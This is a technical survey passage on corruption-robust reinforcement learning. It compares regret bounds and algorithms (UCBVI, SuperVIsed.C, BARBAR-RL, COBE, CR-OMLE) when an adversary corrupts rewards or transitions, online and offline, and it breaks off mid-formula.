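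The second row is the setting of Wu and colleagues, in which the learner knows C. The reward attack on the tabular tree forces a loss of order CSA. A transition adversary can force the same loss if the good pair leads to a state with reward 1 and every other pair leads to a state with reward 0. The adversary sends the agent to the zero-reward state the first C times the agent tries the good pair, and the same counting argument applies. Wu and colleagues' algorithm keeps the corruption term to order CSA, up to logarithms, against both kinds of corruption at once. Altered transitions therefore can't be worse than altered rewards here by more than logarithmic factors and the separate S²A term.

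The third row uses the corruption unit from *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, with rewards of at most 1/H per step. For the reward entry, the agent's first action selects either a good mode, which gives reward 1/H at every later step, or a bad mode, which gives none. Setting the good mode's reward to 0 counts as H × 1/H = 1 per episode, because the unit uses the largest gap at any state-action pair and doesn't add the gaps across steps. After C episodes, the agent has lost about C/2 in one of the two versions.

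For the transition entry, both modes give a reward of 1/H per step while they run. The good mode never fails, while the bad mode fails with probability 1/H at each step and gives no reward afterward. The adversary makes the good mode fail at the same rate, which also counts as corruption of 1 per episode. For H = 100, failures reduce the value of an episode from 0.99 to 0.63. The agent therefore loses at least 0.18 per episode on average in one of the versions.

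In this unit, altered rewards are slightly more powerful than altered transitions. By the perturbation bound, a budget of c in one episode allows a reward change of c/H at every step, which can change the value by c. The same budget also allows a probability shift of c/H at every step, but this changes the value by less than c/2 because shifts late in the episode have little remaining reward to affect.

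The upper bound of √K + C in that setting omits factors of S, A and H, so corrupted transitions might still cause more regret than corrupted rewards through those factors. No published theorem appears to separate the two at equal corruption budget when regret is measured against the clean MDP and C counts corrupted episodes or Bellman error. Such a theorem would need a lower bound for corrupted transitions that exceeds an upper bound for corrupted rewards, with C in the same unit and the factors of S, A and H explicit in both bounds.

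Some published upper bounds grow faster with transition corruption than with reward corruption, but they don't prove that corrupted transitions must cause more regret. Against a weak adversary, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound with a corruption term of (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ), again omitting S, A and H. This term is 100 with a hundred units of reward corruption alone, and 10,100 with a hundred units of transition corruption alone. The difference arises because the algorithm reruns an exploration routine if it doesn't finish on schedule, which can happen when transitions are corrupted. The later bound of √K + C has no such product, so the product is due to the algorithm rather than the problem itself. Chen and colleagues' bound for a strong adversary instead has a term of (Cᵖ + Cʳ)², which grows equally with either kind of corruption.

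Ye and colleagues' lower bound of order dHC could also mislead readers into attributing the factor of H to transition corruption, since their adversary alters only transitions. In their four-state MDP, let the hidden action give an immediate reward of 1 and the other actions give 0, with no further reward in the episode. A strong adversary that can alter C units of reward at each stage can then hide the good action for C tries per stage. The counting argument gives a loss of about (H − 2)(d − 1)C/2, which is again of order dHC. A reward adversary with a separate budget for each stage can therefore cause the same factor of H.

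## Exploration: which costs belong to the problem and which to the algorithm

Several published upper bounds grow faster with corruption than any known lower bound. The learner's exploration method often explains the gap, because it determines how far the effects of a few false observations spread. According to Lykouris and colleagues, optimistic learners are too easily misled, and learners that eliminate actions naively can take exponentially long even without corruption.

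### How a few early samples mislead an optimistic learner

UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) is a standard optimistic algorithm. It works backwards from the last step and, much like CR-MVP, ranks actions by their estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. Without an allowance for corruption, the bonus shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n visits.

Suppose the agent has two actions at the start. The "safe" action gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. The "gate" action normally leads to a state from which a good policy collects 1, but the adversary sends the agent to a dead end whenever it tries this action. The agent already knows that the dead end is worth nothing. Let K = 10,000 and let the bonus be √(ln K/n).

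After 37 failures, the estimate for the gate action is √(9.21/37), or about 0.499. The estimate for the safe action never falls below 0.5, so the learner never tries the gate again. It loses 1/2 in each remaining episode, about 4,980 in total, because of at most 37 corrupted transitions.

In a larger MDP, value iteration carries the low estimate back to every earlier state from which the agent could have reached the gate, and the learner gathers no data about anything beyond the gate. If the learner knows the corruption budget C, it can add a term of order C/n to the bonus, as in bandits. The gate would then still look attractive after 37 failures, and later uncorrupted samples would raise its average.

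### Why uniform elimination takes so long

Active arm elimination, the bandit method from the opening section, samples the surviving arms equally, so the learner picks each one with probability at least 1/A until eliminating it. The obvious extension to MDPs keeps a set of surviving actions for every state and step, and chooses uniformly from the set for the current state and step.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that this extension fails. Their theorem covers algorithms with three properties:

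- The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value of each action, and drops an action only if its upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate.
- At each step it chooses uniformly, and independently of its other choices, among the surviving actions.
- On every MDP with the given states, actions and horizon, there is a probability of at least 1/2 that all its estimates are valid throughout and that it never drops an optimal action.

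For every H ≥ 1 and A ≥ 2, there is an MDP with H + 1 states and A actions on which any such algorithm has expected regret of at least K/8 if K ≤ A^H/4. The MDP is the same in every episode, so C = 0.

The hard MDP is a combination lock with a chain of H states and a sink. At each state in the chain, one action moves the agent to the next state and all the others send it to the sink, where it stays. The only reward is 1, for taking the correct action in the last state of the chain. The proof compares the lock with a blank MDP that has the same transitions and no reward.

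1. In the blank MDP every action is optimal, since all of them are worth 0. As long as the algorithm's estimates are valid, it can't drop anything.
2. An algorithm that has dropped nothing enters the whole combination with probability A^(−H) in each episode. Over K ≤ A^H/4 episodes, the probability that it ever does so is at most 1/4.
3. So with probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the algorithm goes through all K episodes of the blank MDP without dropping an action or entering the combination.
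4. The lock and the blank MDP produce identical observations until the agent enters the combination. The same event therefore has the same probability in the lock.
5. In the lock, an episode of uniform play loses 1 − A^(−H), which is at least 1/2. Multiplying by K and by 1/4 gives K/8.

With four actions and ten steps, A^H is about a million. The theorem then applies to runs of up to 262,144 episodes, and in a run of that length the algorithm loses at least 32,768. The constant 1/8 is conservative. If the algorithm's estimates are valid with probability 0.99 and K is 1% of A^H, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.98K.

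### Why the bound doesn't apply to every learner

An optimistic learner opens the lock easily. Suppose it knows that outcomes are deterministic, so it learns what a state-action pair does by trying it once. Until it finds the reward of 1, it always follows a plan that it predicts will earn that reward, so an episode can fail only if the learner tries some pair for the first time. The lock with H = 10 and A = 4 has 44 pairs, including those in the sink, so the learner fails at most 44 times.

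Lykouris and colleagues make the same point about the algorithms in their theorem. The bound holds however good the algorithm's estimates are, even if always taking the action with the highest upper estimate would give low regret. They also count combination locks among the problems with the sharpest separation between good and bad actions, where learning should be quick. The exponential loss comes from multiplying the probabilities of many independent uniform choices.

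We can see this from the quantifiers, without analyzing the lock. The theorem covers only algorithms of this kind, whereas the hiding arguments in the earlier sections hold for every algorithm.

### Optimism inside active sets

SuperVIsed.C, the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, chooses optimistically among the actions that have not been eliminated. It runs about log₂(HK) versions of UCBVI, called base learners. Each learner ℓ has its own dataset, drawn from a random fraction of about 2^(−ℓ) of the episodes, so it can tolerate about 2^ℓ corrupted episodes. If 500 episodes are corrupted (C = 500), learner 9 uses about one episode in 512, so its dataset contains less than one corrupted episode on average. A small increase in its exploration bonus is enough to account for that corruption.

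Before each episode, the most tolerant learner starts with all the actions, removes those that its estimates rule out, and passes the rest to the next learner. Each subsequent learner does the same with the actions it receives. Removals last only one episode, so an action can return when the estimates improve. Each learner recommends the action with the highest upper estimate among those it received, so at every step of the lock it picks the most promising action instead of a random one.

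Multi-layer bandit algorithms don't have to account for the agent's state. In an MDP, a learner misled by the adversary may steer the agent into states that the more tolerant learners never visit, leaving them with no data to correct it. Lykouris and colleagues call this trajectory mismatch and address it by switching learners in the middle of an episode. The least tolerant learner starts, and at each step there is a small chance that a more tolerant one takes over from the current state. From learner 1, the probability of switching to learner n at a given step is 2^(−(n−1))/(2nH).

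UCBVI stops choosing bad actions without explicitly eliminating them. Each learner therefore computes a second set of estimates from all the data, with a bonus enlarged by 2^ℓH²/n to allow for corruption, and uses the lower of the two upper estimates.

The handovers make the corruption term large. The learner that can tolerate C corrupted episodes takes over at a given step with a probability of only about 1/(CH), ignoring logarithms. The proof has to measure the misled learners' mistakes on trajectories where the takeover occurs, which multiplies the estimation errors by roughly CH. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, these errors add up to √K from noise plus C from corruption, and multiplying by C gives C√K + C².

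The full bound, for rewards of up to 1 per step and without logarithms, is

Regret(K) ≤ order of min{CH^3.5 √(SAK), CH⁴G} + H⁶(S²AC + SAC²).

Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, taken to be at least 1, and G is the gap complexity, which is small for easy problems. For each state-action pair, gap(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards, at the step where this loss is smallest. G is the sum of H/gap(s,a) over the pairs that are never optimal, plus H²N/gap_min, where N is the number of pairs that are optimal at some step and gap_min is the smallest non-zero gap.

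Surprisingly, the elaborate algorithm has no advantage in the worst case over a simple one in the same paper. The simple algorithm is UCBVI with its bonus enlarged by c̄H²/n, where c̄ is a guess at the largest possible C. If the guess is high enough, its regret is at most of order

min{√(SAHK), G} + S²A + c̄SA,

times a power of H. Setting c̄ to √(HK/(SA)) keeps regret at the order of the ordinary noise term for every C up to that level, without knowing C. Above it, there is no guarantee. SuperVIsed.C does better when corruption is low and G is small, because its regret then grows only logarithmically with K.

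### Making the corruption term additive

Chen and colleagues remove the product C√K by evaluating whole policies. Their routine EstAll evaluates all policies from shared data, because there are too many to treat each as a separate bandit arm. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic Markov policies. This is a form of reward-free exploration, in which the agent acts to gather data for evaluating any policy, not to earn high rewards.

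EstAll stores the observed outcomes for each state-action pair. To evaluate a policy, it simulates episodes by drawing an unused outcome at each step. If the outcomes for some pair run out too often, the agent runs that policy in the real environment and stores the results. With high probability, each such run either collects the first substantial data for a neglected pair or roughly doubles the data stored for it. So only about SA policies, times a logarithmic factor, need real episodes. The number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and this logarithm is about 139 in the example.

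For a weak adversary, their algorithm BARBAR-RL groups policies by how far they seem to fall short of the best one and runs EstAll on each group. Groups that look worse get fewer episodes, but they never disappear, so a good policy with falsified early results can recover. The adversary can't predict which group the next episode will serve, so each group suffers corruption roughly in proportion to its share. For total rewards of up to H, regret is at most of order

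S²A^1.5H² min{√H, √(SA)} × min{√K, 1/Δ} + S²A²H²Cᵖ + SACʳ + (Cᵖ)²/H + CᵖCʳ/H²,

where Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the best of the inferior ones.

The quadratic terms come from restarts. When corrupted transitions stop EstAll from finishing, BARBAR-RL discards that attempt and uses its old estimates to allocate episodes in the next one. Chen and colleagues describe an adversary that first corrupts one round of estimates undetected and then forces repeated restarts, so the algorithm keeps acting on the bad estimates and cannot correct them.

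Random allocation doesn't protect against a strong adversary, because the adversary sees which policy the agent is following. A second algorithm permanently eliminates policies. Its margin of error is wide enough that the best policy survives if the total corruption is at most about √(HK). Its noise term is the one above with √K in place of the minimum, and its corruption term is of order (Cʳ)²/(SAH³) + SAH(Cᵖ)². The combination-lock bound doesn't apply to this algorithm, even though it eliminates policies, because it doesn't choose uniformly among actions at each step.

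### Removing the square when C is unknown

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* gets rid of the remaining square against a weak adversary. Wei, Dann and Zimmert start from an algorithm that needs to know the budget, such as the simple version of UCBVI, and run several copies with different guesses. Their method, COBE, works like this:

1. Copy i assumes that total corruption is at most 2^i. The smallest guess, 2^k, starts at about √K, ignoring S, A and H.
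2. In each episode COBE picks a copy at random, choosing copy i with a probability that halves each time i increases by 1. A copy with a larger guess plays less often and so meets a smaller share of the corruption. Each copy then has to guard against about the same amount.
3. COBE compares the copies' total rewards, adjusted for how often each has played. If a more cautious copy is clearly ahead of a less cautious one, the smallest guess must have been too low. COBE drops it and starts again with the next.

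Why doesn't this multiply √K by C, as the layers in SuperVIsed.C do? Suppose C is above √K. The first copy with a high enough guess plays in a fraction of about √K/C of the episodes. Its noise term, scaled up from that fraction to the whole run, is of order

√(K × C/√K) = √(C√K) ≤ (C + √K)/2.

The last step uses the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to turn a product into a sum. With K = 10,000 and C = 500, the left side is about 224 and the right side is 300. If C is below √K, even the least cautious copy uses a large enough guess.

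With total reward at most 1, and C measured as H times the largest Bellman gap, COBE's regret is at most of order

√(SAK) + S²A + SAC,

times an unspecified power of H. A second algorithm, G-COBE, also exploits gaps. It picks out a candidate for the best policy and repeatedly compares it with COBE running on all the other policies. Its regret is at most of order

min{S²A/Δ, √(S²AK)} + S²A + SAC,

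again times a power of H. The worst-case noise term is larger than COBE's by a factor of √S, because the analysis merges the coefficient SA of the noise with the S²A of the lower-order term. Here Δ is the difference between the best and second-best policies, and it is 0 if two policies tie for best. Chen and colleagues allow ties.

A gap between policies can be far smaller than a gap between actions. If the agent reaches some state with probability 0.01 and a wrong action there loses 0.5, the action gap is 0.5 but the policy gap Δ is only 0.005. Then 1/Δ is 200, which does not improve on √K when √K is 100. Wei and colleagues leave open whether min{G, √K} + C is achievable.

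### A test for fundamental costs

An upper bound limits the regret of one algorithm. A term in that bound is fundamental to the problem only if a lower bound for all algorithms matches it, with the same adversary, unit of corruption, benchmark and knowledge of C. If another algorithm provably does better in the same setting, the term is due to the first algorithm. If neither result exists, the question is open, and the lack of a lower bound isn't evidence that the term is avoidable.

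| Cost | Setting | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of order K for about A^H episodes | No corruption | Optimistic learners avoid it | Method |
| C√K | Weak adversary, C unknown | Chen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues avoid it | Method |
| C² | Weak adversary, C unknown | Wei and colleagues avoid it | Method |
| C² added to √K | Strong adversary, C unknown | The hiding argument for unknown C matches it | Problem, but factors of S, A and H unsettled |
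| C | Weak adversary | The weak hiding attack matches it | Problem |
| SA multiplying C | Strong adversary, C known | The tabular tree matches it | Problem |
| SA multiplying C | Weak adversary | Lower bound of order C only | Open for corrupted transitions |

The rows for C² have opposite conclusions because the adversaries differ. Wei and colleagues note that in linear bandits, C² is unavoidable against an adversary who sees the current action.

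The last row is easy to misread because Wei and colleagues say their bound matches the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which assumes a strong adversary. Against a weak adversary, the limit of 2C from the previous section covers corrupted rewards, so SA could be fundamental only when transitions are corrupted.

A term in a regret bound can also come from the proof without reflecting regret that the algorithm incurs. There is an example in which BARBAR incurs regret of order AC, but Lykouris and colleagues give no comparable example for the C√K term in SuperVIsed.C's guarantee, so SuperVIsed.C may do better than its guarantee.

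### Which guarantees stay below K

If an episode is worth at most 1, a bound of order K or more is useless. The table omits S, A, H, constants and logarithms. Its entries are for an adversary that uses one unit of corruption in each episode it attacks, so the different definitions of C agree up to factors of H.

| Guarantee | Form | C = √K | K = 10,000, C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, SuperVIsed.C | C√K + C² | 2K | 300,000 |
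| Lykouris and colleagues, UCBVI with c̄ = √K | 2√K if C ≤ √K | 2√K | none |
| Chen and colleagues, weak adversary, transitions only | √K + C + C² | K + 2√K | 250,600 |
| Chen and colleagues, weak adversary, rewards only | √K + C | 2√K | 600 |
| Chen and colleagues, strong adversary | √K + C² | K + √K | 250,100 |
| Wei and colleagues, COBE | √K + C | 2√K | 600 |

At C = √K, guarantees quadratic in C have just become uninformative. At C = 500, only the bounds for COBE and for the reward-only case of Chen and colleagues are still below K. Large gaps don't bring the SuperVIsed.C bound below K, because they shrink its C√K term but not its C² term, which alone is 250,000.

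Putting S and A back changes the picture considerably. Take S = 10 and A = 4, still without powers of H, and use the versions that Wei and colleagues restate on a common scale:

- COBE's bound is 632 + 400 + 40C. At C = 100 this is about 5,030, but at C = 500 it is about 21,000, more than twice K. The bound stays below 10,000 only up to C = 224.
- SuperVIsed.C has a bound of (1 + C) × 632 + 400C + 40C², which passes 10,000 once C exceeds 7.
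- BARBAR-RL has a noise term of S²A^1.5√K = 80,000. Its bound says nothing at this K even without corruption, and needs more than 640,000 episodes before it can.

The coefficient in G-COBE's gap-dependent bound contains an explicit factor of 10⁴, so at K = 10,000 the bound exceeds K however large the gap is.

Whether a better algorithm could help at C = 500 depends on the adversary. In the tree with 40 candidate pairs, a strong adversary that can falsify 500 rewards forces an average loss of at least 7,380 over 10,000 episodes, because the agent has time to rule out only 19 pairs. The weak version of the same attack forces a loss of only 487.5. COBE's useless bound of 21,000 is therefore no evidence that every algorithm must do badly against a weak adversary.

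## Function approximation: dimension in place of states and actions

A corruption term of order CSA gives a learner with many states almost no guarantee. If each image from a robot's camera is a separate state, the robot can't try every action in every state even once. Such a learner needs function approximation, which means applying what it learned in one state to others. The learner assumes that the clean MDP belongs to a restricted class of models and looks for members of the class that fit the data. The corruption term then depends on how many independent ways the models can still differ, rather than on the number of state-action pairs.

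### Data shared between pairs

In a linear MDP, the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′), where the agent knows the feature vector φ but not μₕ. Suppose there are two features, and state-action pair X has φ = (1, 0), pair Y has φ = (0, 1), and every other pair has φ = (w, 1 − w) for some known w. Every pair's next-state distribution is then a mixture of the same two unknown distributions with known weights, however many states there are. If X leads to "high" with probability 0.8 and Y does so with probability 0.4, a pair Z with w = 1/2 leads there with probability 0.6, which the agent can work out from X and Y without trying Z.

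The usual measure of the agent's uncertainty about a pair is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over past observations plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. We use the identity itself here. After 99 tries of X and none of Y, the uncertainty is 0.1 for X, 1 for Y and about 0.5 for Z. After 99 tries of Y as well, it drops to 0.07 for Z, which is lower than for X or Y because Z's estimate averages the other two.

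False data spread in the same way. An adversary that falsifies ten of the 99 outcomes of X can shift X's estimated probability by about 0.1 and Z's by 0.05 without changing any of Z's outcomes. But to hide Z's true behaviour, it has to falsify data along a whole direction in feature space, not just Z's outcomes, because clean data from X and Y would reveal that behaviour.

### The eluder dimension

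The eluder dimension extends this count of directions to models that need not be linear. Ye and colleagues use a version based on total variation distance (TV). Fix a threshold ε. A pair z is a surprise after the pairs z₁, …, z_m if the class contains two models M and M′ such that

Σᵢ TV(P_M(·|zᵢ), P_M′(·|zᵢ))² ≤ ε², but TV(P_M(·|z), P_M′(·|z)) > ε.

In other words, the two models nearly agree about everything tried so far but disagree about z. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each pair is a surprise after the ones before it. (Formally, the definition starts from a minimum threshold and allows any threshold at or above it.)

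The printed definition says "there exists" where it should say "for all". As printed, z is predictable if there is some pair of models for which close agreement on the past implies close agreement at z. Pairing any model with itself satisfies this, so every z would be predictable and every class would have dimension zero.

In the four-state problem from the section on the horizon, the good action at each stage succeeds with probability 3/4 and each of the other d − 1 actions with probability 1/4. Two models with different good actions therefore differ by 1/2 on those two actions and match on the rest. Suppose d = 10 and the threshold is below 1/2. Action 1 is a surprise because the models "1 is good" and "2 is good" differ on it. Action 9 is still a surprise after actions 1 to 8, because "9 is good" and "10 is good" match on all eight but differ on action 9. After actions 1 to 9, no two models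 match on every action tried, so action 10 is not a surprise. The eluder dimension is therefore 9, or d − 1 in general.

Each state-action pair can count toward the dimension only once. If a pair is repeated, any two models that disagree about it by more than ε already disagree too much on the earlier pairs, which include it. The dimension therefore never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. For linear MDPs, Ye and colleagues bound it by order d, regardless of the number of states.

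### How CR-OMLE discounts uncertain samples

Their algorithm, corruption-robust optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (CR-OMLE), keeps a set of plausible models and works as follows:

1. Before each episode, it picks the plausible model with the highest optimal value and follows that model's best policy.
2. For each pair the agent visits, it computes an uncertainty U. This is the largest value, over plausible models, of the model's disagreement with the current best fit at this pair, divided by its disagreement with the best fit on past data.
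3. It gives the observation a weight of 1/σ, where σ = max{1, U/α}.
4. It finds the model with the highest weighted log-likelihood, and keeps every model whose score is within β² of the highest.

In the linear case, U is roughly the uncertainty we calculated for X, Y and Z. With α = 0.1, an observation counts as one fifth if its pair has uncertainty 0.5, and in full if the pair's uncertainty is 0.1 or less. Because the learner can't tell which observations are false, it can only limit the influence of those that few others could contradict.

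To see why this works, suppose the adversary replaces the clean kernel P by P′ at one step. The change can favour a wrong model M in the log-likelihood by an amount that depends on

(P′ − P) × (P_M/P − 1) = (P′/P − 1) × (P_M − P).

The first factor on the right is at most the relative change c, so the sum over next states is at most order c × TV(P_M, P), which the weight then divides by σ. This is why corruption is measured in likelihood ratios, an unusual unit. Plausible models differ on past data by at most order β, so they differ at the new pair by at most order Uβ. Since U/σ ≤ α, all the corruption at one stage shifts the comparison by at most order αβC.

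The tolerance β must cover this shift as well as ordinary noise. For a class of |M| models, it's enough to take β of order √(log|M|) log B + αC, where B is a constant that we come to below. CR-OMLE sets α = √(log|M|) log B / C, which makes the two parts equal. The regret at one stage is at most of order β times the sum of U over the episodes, and it splits into two parts:

- Observations with σ = 1 contribute at most order β√(K × ED), where ED is the eluder dimension.
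- For observations with σ > 1, U equals (U²/σ)/α. The sum of U²/σ is of order ED, up to logarithms, so they contribute β × ED/α, which is of order C × ED.

Adding up the H stages gives the full bound for total rewards of at most 1:

Regret(K) ≤ order of H log B √(K × log|M| × ED) + CH × ED.

Without the weights, corruption would multiply the noise term. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary least squares needs a tolerance of order √C plus noise. Substituting this tolerance into the first part of the calculation above gives √(CK × ED) per stage. With K = 10,000, C = 100 and ED = 10, the unweighted version gives about 3,160 and the weighted version about 316 + 1,000.

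CR-OMLE requires the value of C to set α. If a guess is used instead, it replaces C in the bound, and there is no guarantee when the true C is larger. A guess of √(K log|M|/ED) leaves the order of the noise term unchanged apart from log B. The algorithm is also impractical for most model classes, since it has to search all the models in every episode.

### The bounded likelihood-ratio assumption

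The constant B comes from an assumption about the model class. For every model M in the class and every stage, state-action pair and next state, both P/P_M and P_M/P must be at most B, where P is the clean kernel and P_M is the kernel of M. Every model must therefore allow the same next states as the clean MDP. In the four-state class, B is 3.

This assumption is separate from the equal-support condition, which restricts the adversary. The assumption limits how far one observation can move the comparison between two models, since a model that gives an observed move probability zero would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity. It also excludes some natural problems, such as a combination lock with an unknown code. No finite B exists there because each model makes some moves certain that another makes impossible. If every possible move has probability at least p, B is at most 1/p and adds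 only a logarithm to the noise term.

### Is the dimension necessary?

For linear MDPs, the corruption term in the upper bound is of order dHC, which matches the lower bound from the hidden-action construction. The match is closer on the hard class itself, which has eluder dimension d − 1, so the corruption term is CH(d − 1) in the upper bound and C(H − 2)(d − 1)/64 in the lower bound.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, though. With d = 10, H = 12 and C = 20, CH × ED is 2,160, and the proof of the upper bound multiplies this by at least 72. The published lower bound is 28, and the counting argument raises it to 209. For the same class, log|M| is about 23 and the noise term is about 190√K, ignoring constants, so the upper bound is vacuous until K passes 36,000.

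The number of states can also re-enter the bound through log|M|. Ye and colleagues assume a finite class and suggest approximating an infinite one by a finite set. For the class of all linear MDPs with given features, μₕ has d unknown numbers for every next state, so the logarithm of the size of the finite approximation grows with S. The dimension replaces S in the corruption term, but it replaces S in the noise term only if the learner starts with a small enough class.

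Ye and colleagues prove no lower bound for general model classes, and a small example shows that CH × ED can't be necessary for all of them. Take d actions, one of which gives reward 1 while the others give 0, and add an action "ask" that gives no reward but leads to a state naming the good action. The eluder dimension is still at least d − 1, because the longest sequence of surprises can leave out "ask". But if the adversary corrupts at most C episodes, the learner can ask 2C + 1 times, believe the majority and choose correctly from then on. It loses at most 2C + 1, however large d is. (Making all outcomes possible, as the ratio assumption requires, changes only constants and logarithms.)

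The eluder dimension counts surprising observations in the worst possible order, but a learner may be able to choose a better order. CR-OMLE would not choose the better order, because an optimistic learner has no reason to take an action known to give no reward. A lower bound for a particular class therefore requires a proof that no better order is available. For linear MDPs, dHC is the worst case over all problems of dimension d, and a learner with extra information about its problem may have lower regret.

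### Corrupted rewards in linear MDPs

CR-OMLE assumes that rewards are known and uncorrupted. *Logarithmic Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the adversary corrupts rewards but not transitions. This strong adversary sees both the action and the sampled reward before changing the reward. C limits the total change at each step, and each clean reward lies between −1 and 1.

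Standard methods for linear MDPs estimate the reward and the value of the next state in a single regression, so false rewards contaminate both estimates. The algorithm DW-LSVI-UCB (double-weighted least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) runs two. The regression for rewards discounts uncertain samples, much as CR-OMLE does. The regression for transitions has clean data, and gives more weight to observations whose next value varies less. If the learner knows C, the main terms of its regret bound are

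d²H⁴ log²K / gap_min + CdH²,

up to smaller logarithmic factors, where gap_min is the smallest non-zero loss from a single wrong action.

The lower bound from the hidden-action construction for transitions doesn't apply here, because this adversary can't alter transitions. With rewards of up to 1 per step, that bound is of order dH²C, so it could easily be mistaken for an exact match to the corruption term.

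The right comparison is with the attack on rewards alone from the section on transitions and rewards, which hides an action with reward 1 at every stage. If each step has a single state with d actions, which makes a linear MDP of dimension d, that attack forces an average regret of at least

H(d − 1)(C + 1)/2,

provided that K ≥ d(C + 1). This is of order dHC, so the upper bound is larger by a factor of H. With d = 10, H = 12 and C = 20, the lower bound is 1,134 and CdH² is 28,800.

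The extra factor of H seems to come from the proof. Zhao and colleagues write the regret as a sum of losses over the H steps and bound each step's loss by the estimation errors at that step and all later ones. This gives order CdH per step and CdH² in total, because an error in the last reward is counted H times. A regret bound for an optimistic algorithm can instead count each step's reward error once, which gives a corruption term of CdH. Removing the extra H this way may also mean losing the logarithmic dependence on K.

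They also sketch a lower bound for learners that don't know C. If an algorithm's regret on clean problems is at most R, then corruption of order R/(dH) can make its regret proportional to K on some problem. The reasoning is the same as in the tabular case with unknown C, except that the learner now has dH choices to explore while keeping its regret within R. Because the bound assumes C is unknown, it doesn't help determine whether CdH² is tight for algorithms that know C.

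The bound also has terms that depend on neither C nor the gap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are d⁴H⁹ + d^7.5H⁶ + d^6.75H⁷, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ in the example. Regret grows by at most 24 per episode, so the bound is weaker than this trivial limit for the first ten trillion episodes. The result is much more useful for showing how the bound scales with C and K than for estimating regret.

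### Fixed datasets

An offline learner has only n recorded episodes and can't retry an action whose record looks doubtful, so its loss depends on how well the dataset covers the alternatives.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' lower bound of order dε, where ε is the corrupted fraction of the records, holds even if the adversary corrupts only rewards. A one-step example explains the factor d. Suppose n records are split evenly among d actions. One action succeeds with probability 1/2 + dε, and the others succeed with probability 1/2. The adversary can make the best action look like the others by turning about εn of its successes into failures. The learner can then only guess, and on average its success probability is (1 − 1/d)dε below the best action's. With ten actions and 1% of the records corrupted, the shortfall is 0.09, and more data with the same corrupted fraction won't reduce it.

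Ye, Yang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm had a corruption term of order d√(ζ/n), where ζ is the total corruption over all steps. Ye, Yang and colleagues reduce this to dζ/n by weighting samples, and they describe the result as matching the lower bound. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and ζ = 100, the term falls from 1 to 0.1. The match covers only d and the amount of corruption. They convert units by ε = ζ/(nH), which turns dζ/n into dHε, so the dependence on H needs a separate check. Ye, Yang and colleagues' adversary acts while the data are being collected, whereas Zhang and colleagues' adversary acts afterwards. An attack on rewards alone works in both settings if the collector doesn't react to rewards, because the attack leaves the rest of the episode unchanged.

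For corrupted transitions, Ye and colleagues state a lower bound in terms of a coverage coefficient, Cov. It is the largest number such that, for any two models in the class, the average squared total variation distance between them over the dataset is at least Cov times their largest squared distance at any state-action pair. In the hidden-action problem, two models disagree about only two actions at a stage, so Cov is roughly the share of episodes that test the least-tested candidates there. The adversary falsifies every record of the good action, about n × Cov of them at each stage. With a budget of C per stage, it can hide a gap of order C/(n × Cov), and the learner's policy falls short of optimal by an amount of that order.

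Their upper bound is CH/(n × Cov), which is H times the lower bound. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the coverage coefficient, which shrinks like 1/H in the hard example, and leave it for future work. In this example, Cov is of order 1/(dH) even with the most favourable data. The lower bound is then dHC/n, which matches the online bound divided by n, and the upper bound is dH²C/n. The coverage coefficient therefore accounts for one factor of H in both bounds, but the second factor in the upper bound remains unexplained.

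The theorem as printed requires the amount of data, n, to be at least of order Cov/C, but this ratio is inverted. The proof requires n > C/(24e × Cov); otherwise, the claimed shortfall could exceed the whole value of an episode. The construction also requires Cov to be at most 1/(4eH(d − 1)), so it doesn't apply to well-explored datasets.

Sparsity can reduce the dependence on d. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. When the data cover every direction in feature space, the corruption term is of order H³s√ε/ξ, where ε is the fraction of records corrupted and ξ measures the coverage of the worst-covered direction. For earlier work, under the same scaling of features, the paper gives √d × ε/ξ, omitting powers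 of H. The new term is smaller only if ε exceeds s²/d. With d = 10,000 and s = 5, more than 0.25% of the records would have to be corrupted. But the new guarantee also works with fewer episodes than features, where the earlier ones are vacuous. Tran and colleagues suspect that a better regression method would improve their bound.

Sparsity alone doesn't prevent the hidden-action attack. If we describe the one-step example with one feature shared by all actions and one for each action, only the shared feature and the good action's own feature matter, but the shortfall is still of order dε. This is consistent with the sparse upper bound because each record tests only one action, so the coverage ξ is at most 1/d, which brings the factor d back into the bound.

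## When every transition may be adversarial

All the corruption bounds so far depend on a budget C. For example, Jin and colleagues' guarantee of √K + Cᵖ becomes useless if the adversary changes the transitions in every episode, because Cᵖ is then of order K. Suppose instead that there is no budget, and the adversary may choose a new transition kernel and new rewards for each episode, as long as it fixes the whole sequence before learning begins. There is then no clean MDP to compare with, so the benchmark is the best fixed policy for that sequence.

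Regret of order √K is still possible. The factor in front of √K depends mainly on what the agent sees after each episode.

### If the agent sees everything afterwards

Suppose that after each episode the agent sees the whole transition kernel and every reward. It can then calculate what every policy would have earned, so it can treat each policy as an expert and try to do nearly as well as the best one. Hedge, the standard method for this, gives each expert a weight, follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and after each episode raises the weights of the experts that would have earned more. With N experts and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret over K episodes is at most of order √(K log N).

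There are A^(HS) deterministic Markov policies, and an episode can be worth H if rewards are at most 1 per step. The regret is therefore at most of order

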